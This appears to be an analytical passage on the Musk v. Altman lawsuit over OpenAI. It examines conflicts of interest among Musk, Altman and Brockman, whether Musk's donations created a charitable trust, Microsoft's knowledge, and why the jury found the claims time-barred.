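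Musk owed loyalty to both organisations when Tesla hired Karpathy, so this was partly a conflict of obligation. But he owned a large part of Tesla and no part of OpenAI, which gave him a personal reason to favour Tesla. Karpathy was free to change jobs, and his move alone does not show that Musk did anything improper. The date of the emails matters more, because if Musk wrote them before he left the board in February 2018, he was planning to take staff from an organisation he helped govern, which a court could treat as disloyal. After that date, recruiting OpenAI's staff was ordinary competition, though asking an insider for information was not. Defendants can also cite this kind of conduct to argue that a claimant has unclean hands.

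Musk resigned from OpenAI's board citing the conflict with Tesla, but he has not applied the same reasoning to xAI, which he founded in 2023 while he was Tesla's chief executive. In January 2024 he openly stated a secondary interest, writing that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of its votes.

Tesla shareholders, including a Rhode Island public pension fund and an Ohio union's pension fund, sued in Delaware in May and June 2024. According to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026), they alleged that Musk had sold Tesla stock on inside information and redirected the company's money and staff to xAI and X while the board did nothing. When the press reported in June 2024 that Nvidia chips meant for Tesla were going to X and xAI, Musk said Tesla had nowhere to turn them on and they would have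 sat in a warehouse.

No court has yet weighed those allegations against that answer. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits because Tesla's bylaws now require such cases to be brought in Texas. Tesla had announced its move to Texas before the investors sued, and its shareholders approved the move a few hours after the last suit was filed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reports that the investors have asked Delaware's top court to revive the cases.

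SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has tried to settle part of the problem in advance. According to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026), SpaceX's charter gives up certain business opportunities that come to Musk and some of its directors, who have no duty to offer them to the company. Within the limits of that clause, Musk could take an opportunity elsewhere without breaching his duty to SpaceX. The clause does not release him from his duty to Tesla, so it does not resolve the conflict for Tesla's shareholders.

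SpaceX also warned investors that conflicts with Musk's other companies "could arise in the future". By Thompson's definition they already exist, since SpaceX acknowledged in the same passage that it was collaborating with Tesla, which Musk also runs. One joint plan is Terafab, a project to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, with one chip for Tesla's robots and vehicles and another for SpaceX's computers in orbit. Electrek (2026) reports that the two companies have agreed only on a general framework and have yet to negotiate the spending and the timetable.

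### Altman's investments

Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI. Most of his fortune comes from investments in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of nine such companies. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. They included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and has no revenue, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

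Altman's stake in Helion is roughly two fifths of his wealth, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion, so it is a strong secondary interest by Thompson's measure. His $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras is less than a thousandth of that wealth, although Cerebras has the larger deal with OpenAI, a $10 billion contract to supply computing power. When Altman called Cerebras a close partner on 5 October 2026, its shares, which had fallen sharply the week before, rose by as much as 9.5 percent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). That rise would add about $300,000 to a $3.2 million holding, an amount few people would expect to influence someone with $4 billion.

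Helion is the harder case. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. When the two firms signed an energy agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides". But he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report that relies largely on unnamed insiders. Some OpenAI employees doubted the technology, and a few avoided the internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their comments would end up in court.

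OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but agreed to a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited the contract while raising money at a valuation of $15 billion. If Altman's share of Helion stayed the same, his stake would rise from $1.7 billion to about $4.7 billion at that valuation. OpenAI may still benefit from the electricity, so the contract does not prove that anyone favoured him.

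Molo also said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks for OpenAI's May 2024 content deal with Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder. Altman answered that the board was to approve the final terms and that he had other people in the room, which he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". His answer describes supervision rather than recusal, because a recused executive would not have been negotiating.

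A chief executive who spent company money on a personal feud would have a conflict of interest even if he earned nothing from it. In 2025, Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company that competes with Musk's SpaceX and in which Altman's husband had invested through the family office. OpenAI has also backed Merge Labs, a rival to Musk's Neuralink. Altman sits on Merge's board but, according to his spokesperson, owns none of the company.

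On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman to provide a briefing and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 by 22 May. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote that he wanted to know whether nonprofit money was inflating the value of companies in which executives held interests. His letter relied on press reports, so it adds no independent evidence. Four days later ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it goes public. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment. Musk is a major donor to the Republican Party, which is a reason for caution about the attorneys general's motives, but the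 holdings they complained about are real.

### Brockman's stake

Brockman's secondary interest, his $30 billion stake in OpenAI, is worth much more. Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026) reports that he testified on 4 May that he had put none of his own money into the company. He had once planned to give the nonprofit $100,000 but never did. Molo asked why he had not donated the bulk of his gains to the nonprofit, and pointed to the journal entry about a $1 billion fortune. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes the entry as a question, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which is weaker evidence of a plan than the statement in KTVU's notes.

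The lawyers also discovered that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office that was then worth $10 million. Altman mentioned it to Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, who warned Musk that Brockman would now have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the message to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that" (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026).

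The gift came in the year the founders were deciding who would control OpenAI, so it created a real conflict of interest. Some evidence suggests that the gift did not determine Brockman's judgment, since the email he and Sutskever sent that September was almost as critical of Altman as of Musk.

Brockman also owned Cerebras shares, and had urged OpenAI to buy the chip maker or merge with it. He testified that he had told colleagues about the shares, though not Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of" (The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*). He added that he had taken no part in OpenAI's decisions on its deal with Cerebras.

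### Would a leader without shares be free of conflict?

A chief executive can profit when her AI company overpays a supplier if she owns a larger share of the supplier than of the company. For example, if she owns 10 percent of a firm that sells the company electricity and no part of the company itself, she gains $10 million by letting it overpay by $100 million. If she also owned 7 percent of the company, the stake that OpenAI reportedly considered giving Altman in 2024, she would lose $7 million as a shareholder and her net gain would be $3 million. In general, overpaying by an amount X changes her wealth by (s − e)X, where s is her share of the supplier and e is her share of the company. An executive with no shares in her company therefore profits from overpaying any supplier in which she has a stake.

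Owning part of OpenAI would therefore have softened Altman's conflict over Helion. Investors had already told the company that his lack of shares worried them, according to Fortune (2024), and the attorneys general made a similar complaint in 2026. But shares would have worsened his conflict when OpenAI's directors decided how much of the business the nonprofit should keep and how much should go to investors and staff. The primary interest in that decision was the charity's purpose, and anyone with shares stood to gain from a smaller portion for the charity, so Brockman had a greater financial conflict than Altman. Altman told senators in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. Someone who loves a job has a strong interest in keeping it, which is also a secondary interest.

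### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and committees

Disclosure lets the people affected judge how serious a conflict is. It fails when they can't act on the information, and it can make matters worse. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which advisers who had disclosed an interest felt free to give more biased advice, while the people they advised felt pressure to satisfy that interest. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where employees who knew about Altman's stake in Helion stayed out of the discussion.

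Zilis did not disclose her relationship with Musk when she joined OpenAI's board. Brockman disclosed his Cerebras shares to colleagues. Directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they could not tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, but Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*). The public saw the list of nine companies only because Musk sued. OpenAI would have to describe such dealings in a prospectus, but the company has reportedly put off its share sale (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

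Recusal, which keeps the person with the conflict out of the decision, does little good if that person has already proposed and recommended the deal, or if the people who decide report to him. Both problems arose with Helion, though OpenAI turned down the investment. Brockman stepped back from the Cerebras contract after he had argued for buying Cerebras.

A person can end a conflict of interest by selling the stake that creates the secondary interest or by giving up the role that creates the duty. Musk and Zilis took the second course when they left OpenAI's board, in 2018 and 2023. Private shares are hard to sell, and Altman has pledged his as security for a JPMorgan credit line that he uses to make further investments. He had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, well after OpenAI's content deal with the company. He left Helion's board in March 2026, explaining that it was hard to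 sit on both boards while the companies explored working together. Leaving ended his duty to Helion but not his financial interest in it, because he kept his shares. Public companies usually avoid the problem by forbidding top executives to hold large outside stakes. OpenAI has been stricter with its investors and has tried to limit their stakes in rival laboratories.

A company can leave a decision to an independent committee whose members have nothing to gain from it. Thompson warns that managing a conflict becomes permitting it unless the oversight is independent and ongoing. After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts. The board has never published the details, so outsiders cannot tell how the committee handled Helion.

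Tesla's investors allege that its directors failed to restrain Musk. At SpaceX, the other directors have little power over him. He held about 85 percent of the votes before the share sale, and only holders of a class of shares that he controls can remove him as chief executive. SpaceX also bars shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own at least 3 percent of the company, a stake that would be worth more than $50 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation it was seeking.

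## Whether Musk's donations bound OpenAI to stay a charity

Investors who suspect a director of disloyalty can sue as part-owners, as Tesla's did. OpenAI's nonprofit has no owners, so Musk sued as a donor. He claimed that his gifts created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for.

### How a charitable trust arises

In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to another (the trustee), who must use it for someone else's benefit. A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as education or medical care. California courts look for a settlor who shows an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to Musk's gifts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of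 15 January 2026. A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury.

Gifts to an existing charity are harder to classify. California judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Under its rules, a gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust, but an outright gift for the charity's general purposes does not. If a gift is conditional, the donor or someone else can claim the money when the charity breaks the condition. California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift unless the gift document expressly provides for forfeiture. Musk had no such document, and he told the court that he claimed no right to get the money back.

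A charity that receives only general gifts still has to follow its founding documents. OpenAI's own lawyers cited a 1953 California decision that treats all the assets of a purely charitable corporation as held in trust for the purposes in its articles. So OpenAI had a duty to its stated mission whatever the terms of Musk's gifts, and state attorneys general could enforce it. Musk had to show that his gifts created a further duty that he could enforce himself.

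### Musk's argument

His case at trial comes down to five premises:

1. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million for a specific charitable purpose.
2. OpenAI and its leaders departed from that purpose.
3. They gained by doing so.
4. A donor may sue over it.
5. Microsoft knowingly helped.

No court has decided whether premises 1 to 3 are true. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the verdict form then required them to skip every question about whether he had proved his claims (Chakraborty, *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*). Gonzalez Rogers decided premise 4 in Musk's favour as a question of law. She thought the evidence on premise 5 was strong enough to go to a jury, but the jurors never reached that question.

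Both sides have claimed more than the jury found. Defence counsel told The American Lawyer (2026) that they had used one argument to show both that the claims were late and that they lacked merit, and that "the jury agreed". The verdict form records agreement only that the claims were late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves, which the jury did not find either.

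### Did the gifts carry a specific purpose?

Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. In March 2025, the judge described the total as undisputed and more than $44 million in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In January 2026, she put it at about $38 million. The donations had no gift agreement, so Musk had to prove their purpose from other documents and his own testimony.

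The most formal of these documents is the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015. It states that OpenAI exists to fund work on AI technology, from research to distribution, that the technology will benefit the public, and that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". It also states that OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning publish it for anyone to use. The words "seek" and "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020, five months before Musk stopped paying its rent. The amendment removed the reference to open source and promised only that OpenAI would seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit.

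Musk also relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman described the organisation's altruistic aims to him, and Musk replied, "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. The emails are good evidence that the founders shared a public aim, but weaker evidence that Musk attached terms to his money, because he was mostly agreeing with someone else's description of the charity. In the 2015 and 2016 passages that the judge quoted, he said nothing about what should happen to his gifts if the charity changed.

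These emails were Musk's main evidence on this point when he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from taking any step towards becoming a for-profit before trial. He had to show that he would probably win, that he faced harm no later judgment could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured him. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of winning on the trust claim "a toss-up".

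She was much more sympathetic to Musk on the other tests. If a trust existed, she wrote, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards him, because Altman and Brockman had made founding commitments not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to turn a nonprofit into a business causes serious harm, and she offered an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that a charitable trust might well exist but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

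By the trial, Musk also had fuller evidence of the assurances he received in September 2017. Besides Altman's email about his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, Zilis had reported to Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure and that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". OpenAI (2025), in its October motion for summary judgment, called these expressions of present feeling, too vague to bind anyone. Their date is a bigger problem for the trust claim, because Musk had already stopped his quarterly gifts by August 2017. The assurances could have influenced only the rent he paid afterwards, including just under $10 million after he left the board. A later promise may show how people understood an earlier gift, but it cannot give that gift a purpose it lacked when he made it.

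OpenAI's best objection to premise 1 is that Musk's gifts were general support. OpenAI argued that when his lawyers had to name the restrictions on the gifts, they could point only to commitments in its certificate, its charter and other public documents, which apply to every donor's money. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk could read them but did not object. He could be specific about what a gift was for, as when he paid rent for particular offices. He also gave some Teslas and named the four employees who should get them, and according to OpenAI they did.

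OpenAI's second objection concerned how the money reached it. Musk first gave through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. It acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, receiving tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Musk then gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once and can later advise where the money should go, but the fund owns the money and need not follow the advice. Musk's agreements described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable. OpenAI argued that Musk could not have imposed binding terms on money he no longer owned, and that the settlors, if there were any, were YC.org and the two funds.

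Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk as the settlor. Nobody had identified an instance in which an intermediary failed to pass his money on to OpenAI as directed, and she wrote that if using an intermediary destroyed a donor's claim, a "large swath" of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce. This is a practical reason to treat the gift as Musk's, but it does less to show what terms came with the gift, since the funds' own rules left him so little power to set any.

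Musk testified before trial that his gifts carried two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. In her January 2026 order, the judge found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached those terms and left the question to the jury. She rejected OpenAI's argument that a specific purpose must go beyond the charity's own mission, reasoning that a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust even though research is part of what a research hospital does.

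Her instructions to the jury in May were less helpful to Musk. She told the jurors that a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease" would count but a gift to the hospital generally would not, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. By then his lawyers described the purpose of his donations as developing AI safely and on an open-source basis, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone, which is close to a description of OpenAI as a whole. The evidence that everyone meant OpenAI to serve the public is strong, but the evidence that Musk tied his own money to a more definite purpose depends heavily on his word.

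### Did OpenAI depart from the purpose?

In 2019, after Musk had left, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed as a nonprofit into the new for-profit company. OpenAI's representative testified that the overall ceiling on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would get its share only above that. Altman had told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that he told Musk about the size of the ceiling or the transfer of assets.

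OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft show how large a capped profit could be. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion for rights to as much as $20 billion. In 2021 it added $2 billion for up to $12 billion, and in 2023 it agreed to add $10 billion for up to $60 billion. The last cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. When the press reported in September 2020 that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open".

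But at trial Musk testified that the first two Microsoft deals, in 2019 and 2021, were no problem from his point of view, and that the defendants "stole the charity" with the third, in 2023. This helped him with the time limit but somewhat weakened his case on premise 2, because the transfer of the staff and technology, the clearest break with the original organisation, came in 2019. His lawyers had to argue that the 2023 deal was different in kind, and they pointed to the larger share of profits and the wider rights to OpenAI's technology that it gave Microsoft.

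The most quoted evidence of intent is Brockman's private journal, a set of electronic notes that Musk's lawyers obtained before trial. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". After a discussion with Sutskever on 6 November he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. He went on:

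- He could not say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".
- He expected a "very nasty fight" over any conversion, in which Musk would "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him.
- It would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt".

Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making billions and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

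Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read these notes as a sign that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. That reading is possible, but in the line about a lie, Brockman may instead have been warning himself not to make a promise he might break. It counts against him more that, as late as January 2018, he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit because the moral high ground was its "biggest tool". He hedged that promise, but he still hid what he had written in November.

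The journal is weaker evidence for premise 2 than its fame suggests. It records what Brockman wanted in 2017, when Musk was also discussing for-profit structures. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until 2019, and the breach Musk alleged came more than five years after the journal entries. The journal is better evidence of whether Brockman was honest with Musk in 2017, but that matters most for fraud, a claim Musk withdrew before the trial.

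OpenAI replies that the nonprofit still exists and is in charge. The October 2025 restructuring kept the nonprofit in control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake that the defence valued at roughly $200 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the defendants could hardly have stolen a charity they had built into one of the best funded in the world.

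The corporation that received Musk's money is still a nonprofit, which is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had to remain one. It does not answer the claim about open source, which does not depend on the size of the endowment. A large stake also does not show that the foundation uses its control for the public, and a trustee must pursue the purpose as well as look after the money. Altman shared a plan with Microsoft in February 2022 whose aims included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI dropped that aim in May 2025, so anyone who says the nonprofit has lost control has to show that its control is only nominal.

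In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, in which people outside a case offer the judge information or argument, arguing that OpenAI would violate its mission if the nonprofit gave up control of the business. The judge refused the brief on 1 May because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). She was ruling on motions to dismiss, which test whether a complaint states a valid claim, so new facts were of little use. The refusal was not a ruling on whether the employees were right. Four days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The brief could have shown how staff understood the mission, but most of the employees had no way of knowing what Musk had agreed about his gifts.

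### Who gained?

Premise 3 is the easiest to support with figures. Brockman and Sutskever hold stakes worth about $30 billion and $7 billion, and Microsoft's share of the business is worth more than the foundation's. Altman has no direct shares, so Musk's lawyers pointed instead to OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman had invested. They could also quote the certificate's line about private gain.

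It is harder to show that the gains came from a misuse of Musk's gifts. OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and Musk gave a little over a quarter of it. His share of all the money that built the business was far smaller, since Microsoft had put in $13.75 billion by the end of 2024, roughly 360 times as much as he had. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the events he complained about. Musk's side could answer that early money mattered more than its share of the total suggests, because it paid for the researchers and technology that OpenAI moved into the company in 2019. A court would have to calculate how much of the gain it could trace to him, and his expert's estimate was very large.

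OpenAI argued that Musk could not recover for unjust enrichment because he had never expected payment for his gifts. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026. She wrote that an expectation of payment matters when someone sues for the value of services, whereas Musk was suing over an implied agreement that OpenAI had allegedly failed to keep. She left the jury to decide whether the defendants had unjustly kept a benefit, which depends largely on premises 1 and 2. If the gifts were general and OpenAI has stayed within its mission, it may be distasteful for a charity's founders to have made fortunes, but Musk would have no claim to the money.

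### May a donor sue?

For a long time, in most of the United States, only the state's attorney general could enforce the purpose of a donation once a charity had received it. The rule protects charities from donors who want to keep running them and from lawsuits by anyone who disapproves. It also leaves donors unable to enforce the purpose of their gifts if the attorney general has other priorities. *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, from Philanthropy Roundtable, a US group that defends donors' wishes, notes that even a written gift agreement can be hard to enforce. It adds that the group has introduced a model bill in several states to give donors a right to sue.

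California loosened the rule in 1964. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let some of a college's trustees sue, because the attorney general might not be able to catch every abuse and nothing in the law forbade others from helping. It extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. In 2005 a California appeal court allowed a donor to sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery, which UCLA had failed to fill with a qualified person. In 2012 the Restatement (Third) of Trusts listed the settlor, whom the previous edition of 1959 had expressly left out, among those who may sue.

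Gonzalez Rogers relied on this "modern trend" in a footnote to the March 2025 order and explained her reasons in full the following January. She found that Musk had standing (the right to bring the claim) as the settlor, through his special interest in the trust, and under a California statute on charitable corporations. OpenAI had argued that the statute did not cover it because it is incorporated in Delaware, but she pointed out that it had gathered its charitable assets in California and operated there.

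OpenAI's strongest objection was that California has never adopted the newest rule. In its motion, OpenAI quoted the Restatement's comment that the change is a "departure" from traditional doctrine, and argued that a federal judge applying state law should not adopt it before the state's courts do. Two federal trial judges in California had also read the UCLA case narrowly, because the donor's contract sent the money elsewhere if UCLA broke the terms. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so that donor had no more claim to it than Musk had to his donations. She added that California courts consult the newer Restatement without adopting it line by line. But the 2022 decision she relied on most for this point concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust, and OpenAI says it did not address settlors.

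OpenAI then argued that Musk lacked standing under the Constitution, which allows federal courts to hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury of their own. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had dismissed a suit by Philip Pinkert, who complained that Charles Schwab charged excessive fees on his donor-advised fund. OpenAI took the case to mean that a donor to such a fund gives up any legal interest in the money. Gonzalez Rogers found Pinkert's case different because he had sued the fund over fees, which he had no right to direct, while Musk sued the final recipient over a gift he had advised the fund to make.

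The judge's reasoning is careful, but it extends the law. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that eventually got the money, and she cited none that had. An appeals court could well disagree with her. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, compared a donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career, and thought that a donor without a binding contract could not stop a nonprofit from converting (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). The comparison fits general gifts better than specific ones, since a university that accepts money for a surgeon cannot spend it on a stadium. So even if Musk had the right to sue, the result would still have depended on premise 1.

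### What Microsoft knew

In California, a person who substantially helps someone else break a duty is liable if they know that the conduct is a breach. A plaintiff must prove knowledge, not just suspicion, but can do so with circumstantial evidence. Nobody disputes that Microsoft supplied money and computers, so the argument was about what its executives knew.

Musk's best document is a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, written after Altman had told Microsoft of plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 record a wish not to "get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", apparently meaning OpenAI. According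 to the notes, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said they needed to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI. Microsoft also knew that Musk was a major donor, and had seen the 2022 plan to take formal control away from the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found this "considerable evidence" and sent the claim to trial.

Microsoft's lawyers replied that nobody had told Microsoft of any conditions on Musk's gifts, and that extensive checks had found none. OpenAI's application for tax exemption had not mentioned any. In each investment agreement, OpenAI had promised that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else.

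Scott's email suggests that Microsoft considered the donors' expectations early. But he was guessing what donors must have thought, which is different from knowing that a particular donor had imposed a binding term. He also sent the email five years before the deal that Musk treated as the breach. The 2022 plan is closer in time and more relevant, but a company can help a nonprofit restructure without believing that the change is unlawful. Premise 5 also depends on premises 1 and 2, because Microsoft could not have known of a breach that did not happen.

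### The claims that fell away before trial

Musk and xAI started with 26 claims, and most failed before anyone testified at trial. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, meaning one the parties had put into words. Musk admitted that no single document contained it, and she did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed one. She let him argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract, but required him to choose between that theory and unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment in October 2025. Dropping the implied-contract claim also ended his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract.

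The racketeering claims relied on a federal law against running an organisation through a pattern of crimes, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. Gonzalez Rogers found that developing technology and creating subsidiaries are not crimes of that kind. Musk amended his complaint, but she permanently dismissed the claims in August 2025. According to MLex (2025), she found that the messages to Musk in 2015 and 2017 did not show a fraudulent enterprise and that his newer allegations lacked detail.

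Several other claims failed. Musk and Zilis accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing, but neither was still a member of the nonprofit, so they could not sue on its behalf. They also complained that two people with ties to Microsoft had served on OpenAI's board or observed its meetings, but both had left before the claim was filed. Musk's claim of false advertising under California law failed because his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the December 2015 public statements that he said had misled him.

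Musk could have put fraud to the jury, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January 2026 that Brockman's notes and the 2017 assurances justified a trial on it. Mealey's' *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that she let him withdraw both fraud claims on 24 April, three days before jury selection. His lawyers said they wanted to streamline the case and concentrate on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), he also had little more to gain from the fraud claims, because he no longer sought compensation for himself and the judge had ruled that he could not get punitive damages without it.

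A fraud claim would also have required Musk to prove that he reasonably believed the 2017 assurances, and he had testified before trial that he began to suspect that year that he was being "swindled". Dropping the claim avoided that problem, but it was the claim that Brockman's journal supported best. It was also the only claim over the 2017 assurances that did not depend on his donations having created a trust or an implied agreement. The verdict form given to jurors in May had no question about whether anyone had lied to him.

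## Why the court found that Musk sued too late

The jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they could consider whether his gifts had created a trust. A statute of limitations sets how long a claimant has to sue. Legislatures set these limits because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people need to be able to rely on old arrangements without fearing a lawsuit. In Musk v. Altman, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors to allow three years for breach of charitable trust and for the claim that Microsoft had aided that breach, and two years for unjust enrichment.

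### When the period starts

The limitations period normally starts when the last element of a claim is in place. California's discovery rule delays the start until the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. Suppose a charity secretly sells a building in 2015 and the donor who paid for it reads about the sale in 2020. A three-year period would run from 2020. If the charity had sent him an annual report in 2016 that mentioned the sale, a court would probably count from 2016, even if he never read the report.

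The limitations period can start before a claimant is certain of the harm. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI cited a California appeal decision under which it is enough to learn facts that "should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes a similar instruction given to the jurors. To delay the start, Musk had to show that he knew of no facts that would have caused "a reasonable person to suspect" the harm, and that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered them. This was hard to show because he had already testified that he had suspicions in 2017.

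### The cutoff dates and the events around them

Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff was 5 August 2021 for claims with a three-year limit and 5 August 2022 for claims with a two-year limit. He did not sue Microsoft until 14 November 2024, so the cutoff for that claim was 14 November 2021. Local News Matters explained that Musk had lost a claim if he knew or should have known before the cutoff that he could bring it.

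Musk's earlier suit in state court did not help him, because a suit that the plaintiff drops generally does not stop the limitations period from running. Even if that suit, filed in February 2024, had counted, it would have moved the cutoff for the trust claim only to the end of February 2021. The claim could then have covered Microsoft's second investment, but Musk said he did not object to it.

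Most of the dates below come from the January 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the parties did not dispute them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects that his co-founders are deceiving him and stops his quarterly gifts |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company; Musk does not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft of the public announcement; Musk does not reply |
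| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last rent payment and writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
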